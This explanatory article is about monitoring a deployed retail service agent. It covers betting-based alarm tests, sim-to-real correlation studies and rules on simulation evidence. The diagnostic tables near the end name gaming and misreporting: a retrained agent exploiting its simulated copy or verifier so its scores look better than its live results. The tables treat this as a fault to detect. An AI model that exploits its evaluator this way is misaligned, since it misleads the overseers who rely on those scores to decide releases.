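A retailer that repeats an ordinary test every day will eventually get a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should allow continuous checking without extra false alarms and ignore harmless changes, such as a new mix of customers whom the model serves equally well. Their method tracks the deployed model's error with confidence intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them.

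*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting for the same problem, as in the test of a data batch. In a simple version for the retailer, the bettor bets that the agent fails more than 5% of cases. Each failure multiplies the bettor's wealth by 7/5, or 1.4, and each success multiplies it by 93/95, or about 0.98. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a 93% success rate divided by its probability at a 95% success rate.

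If the agent resolves exactly 95% of cases, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × (93/95) = 1. As before, raising the alarm when wealth reaches 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. If the agent resolves only 93%, the alarm comes after about 830 cases on average, similar to the fixed test's 820. If it resolves 90%, the alarm comes after about 215, whereas the fixed test would still need all 820.

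A long good period can delay detection of a later decline. After 820 cases at a success rate of 97%, the bettor has typically lost nearly everything. If the rate then falls to 93%, the alarm takes about 3,100 more cases to go off instead of 830. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a model's average risk since monitoring began, and earlier successes can offset later failures in any such average.

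One remedy is to divide the starting wealth equally among twelve bettors and let one begin each month. The retailer raises the alarm when their combined wealth reaches 20 times the starting amount, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year at 5%. To trigger the alarm alone, a bettor has to multiply its share by about 240, so detecting a fall to 93% takes about 1,500 cases, or nearly two months at 820 checked cases a month.

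### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Before the Nubank trials, Alcobaça and colleagues tested the simulator on four deployed versions of the earlier card-support agent, using 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each. The simulated and real scores correlated at 0.74. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in the middle. A random ordering of four versions would do at least this well one time in six, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. A simpler simulator, in which one language model played the customer and another supplied the results of the agent's tool calls, ranked the best version last.

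The same language model graded the real and simulated conversations, so comparing them reveals little about errors the model makes in both. The simulated tools also did not test the bank's own software, including delays and lasting changes to accounts. The live trials included only candidates that had passed the simulation, so they can't show whether the simulation rejected a better one.

Predicting the size of an effect is harder than ranking agents. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026), language models played customers in 67 past marketing experiments at a large online retailer. Each simulated customer saw the old and new versions of an advertisement and decided whether to click. The simulation correctly predicted whether the new version did better or worse in 70% of experiments. Always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57%, and repeating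 a real experiment would agree with the original about 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero don't consider the 70% clear evidence of skill, partly because the simulator tended to predict improvements and most of the recorded effects were positive.

The simulation also greatly exaggerated the effects. Adjusting it to match how customers behaved before each experiment reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77 on 16 of the experiments. A retailer could make a similar correction, but would have to check that it still works after the agent changes.

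Robotics has more direct tests. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared results from three simulators with 1,115 attempts by real robots. Five models controlled the robots under four kinds of change. The table gives the rank correlation between the simulated and real results.

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording of instructions | New objects | Average |
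|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked all five models correctly when the wording changed, but when the appearance changed, it placed the model that performed best on real robots fourth. A simulator that works for one kind of case may therefore fail for another. Chance probably explains some of the errors, since each real score is based on only about 45 attempts.

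Letting the models practise a little in REALM before the test raised its average correlation from 0.70 to 0.88, because the models had adapted to how the simulator looks. *PolaRiS* (2025) also found that practice on a few hundred simulated episodes helped, even when they came from other scenes. But with 20 demonstrations per task instead of 10, REALM's results were a worse guide to which changes would hurt the models most than they had been without any practice. The researchers think the models had overfitted to the simulator. The retailer's agent practises in its copy every month, so its scores there may have the same problem.

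Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model as the simulator and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight versions of a robot controller accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

Rank correlation treats all swaps of neighbours alike, although a swap matters more when the two agents' real performance differs more. Both robotics studies therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation. This is calculated by finding, for each agent, the largest difference in real performance between it and any agent that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averaging these differences across agents. Suppose three service agents resolve 96%, 94% and 85% of live cases. Swapping the first two gives a mean violation of (2 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1.3 points, while swapping the last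 two gives (0 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 6 points. Across the three robot simulators, the average ranged from 3 points for REALM to 13 for SIMPLER.

The number of trials affects these results too. In *RoboWorld* (2026), which compared eight robot controllers, the correlation between a learned simulator and a real-world leaderboard improved with more trials. The meaning of a correlation also depends on what the simulator is compared with. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations from 0.48 to 0.99 for six learned simulators, but these measure agreement with another simulator, not real robots.

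As with prediction-powered inference, many simulated tests can make an estimate from a few real ones more precise if the simulated and real results agree closely case by case. *Sim2Val* (2025) found a high correlation between the two for road-test events that a simulator replayed for two seconds and then continued for eight. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that real and simulated results can correlate poorly in paired robot trials, in which case the simulated trials add little precision. The retailer can check how closely its copy matches the live system by recreating anchor cases in the copy and comparing each result with the real one.

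### Rules for automated driving and medical devices

Regulators also have to decide whether to trust simulated tests that a manufacturer offers as evidence of safety. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria and that manufacturers must monitor and report how vehicles perform after release.

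The rules exist as a global technical regulation and as UN Regulation 185, which takes effect in January 2027 according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a guide by the testing company Foretellix. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. They must also show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, and they must report critical and significant occurrences once the vehicles are in use.

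The draft regulations rely more on this evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by the simulation company rFpro, notes that the regulation sets no particular accuracy threshold for simulators. Manufacturers therefore have to justify each simulator for how they use it. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have them document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that credibility levels and safety margins are still under discussion for virtual tests that would replace physical ones in other vehicle rules.

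For medical devices that use AI, US rules address retraining more directly. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then change an approved device in line with the plan without a further submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes requirements for performance and for labelling or notification. In August 2025, the Food and Drug Administration published final, non-binding guidance on these plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

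Neither set of rules covers a shop's service agent, but the retailer could borrow from both. It could keep a list of what the copy has never represented correctly. Before each retraining, it could also decide what may change, which tests the new agent must pass, and what result would lead it to reverse the release.

### Finding the cause of a decline

An alarm shows that something is wrong but not where. The author inferred the next two tables from the mechanisms and experiments described above, and they are not an established or tested procedure. In the first table, "gap" means the sim-to-real gap.

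| Pattern | Suspected cause | Response if tests confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap widens while the model stays the same | Staleness | Stop retraining until the copy matches new records |
| The gap widens at each retraining | Exploitation of the copy | Restore the last version that passed, then correct the copy or verifier |
| Averages stay steady but rare cases fail | Loss from self-training | Restore a version that still resolves them, and add real examples before retraining |
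| The copy agrees with the records, but randomised actions bring surprises | A self-confirming copy | Stop retraining until the maintainers have used the randomised results to correct the copy |

These patterns can overlap. For example, training in an outdated copy widens the gap both at each retraining and between retrainings. The second table gives a test for each pair of causes.

| Causes to separate | Test | How to read the result |
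|---|---|---|
| Staleness or exploitation | Leave the agent unchanged for a month and keep checking live cases | A growing gap suggests staleness; a steady one suggests exploitation |
| Staleness or self-training loss | Give an earlier agent the new rare cases | If it fails too, the shop has probably changed; if it succeeds, training has probably removed the skill |
| Staleness or a self-confirming copy | Compare the copy's predictions with new results for the agent's usual actions | Errors suggest staleness; agreement, with errors only on randomised actions, suggests a self-confirming copy |
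| Exploitation or self-training loss | Recreate the failed cases in the copy | Success there suggests exploitation; failure there suggests self-training loss |
| Exploitation or a self-confirming copy | Compare predicted and live results for usual and randomised actions separately | Exploitation makes usual actions look too good; a self-confirming copy makes untried ones look too bad |
| Self-training loss or a self-confirming copy | Make the agent take the missing action in the copy | A high score suggests that the agent has lost the action; a low score, with good live results, suggests that the copy is wrong |

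Suppose the overall alarm sounds a month after a release. Engineers run the new agent and the old one on the same 820 recent anchor cases. The new agent resolves 12 cases that the old one gets wrong, but fails 30 that the old one gets right. If the two were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new agent would occur less than 1% of the time. The old agent resolves 95.4% of the cases and the new one 93.2%, so the retailer should restore the old one and stop retraining until it finds the cause.

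Four failures among the 27 rare customs cases should be enough to pause retraining. The retailer should restore an earlier agent for those cases only if that agent does better on the same 27.

Restoring an old version of the agent is the wrong response to a stale copy, because that version probably learned from an even older copy. If the returns window has changed from 30 days to 14, last spring's agent may grant refunds that the current one correctly refuses. When no available version meets the standard on recent cases, the retailer should send the affected cases to human staff while the maintainers repair the copy.
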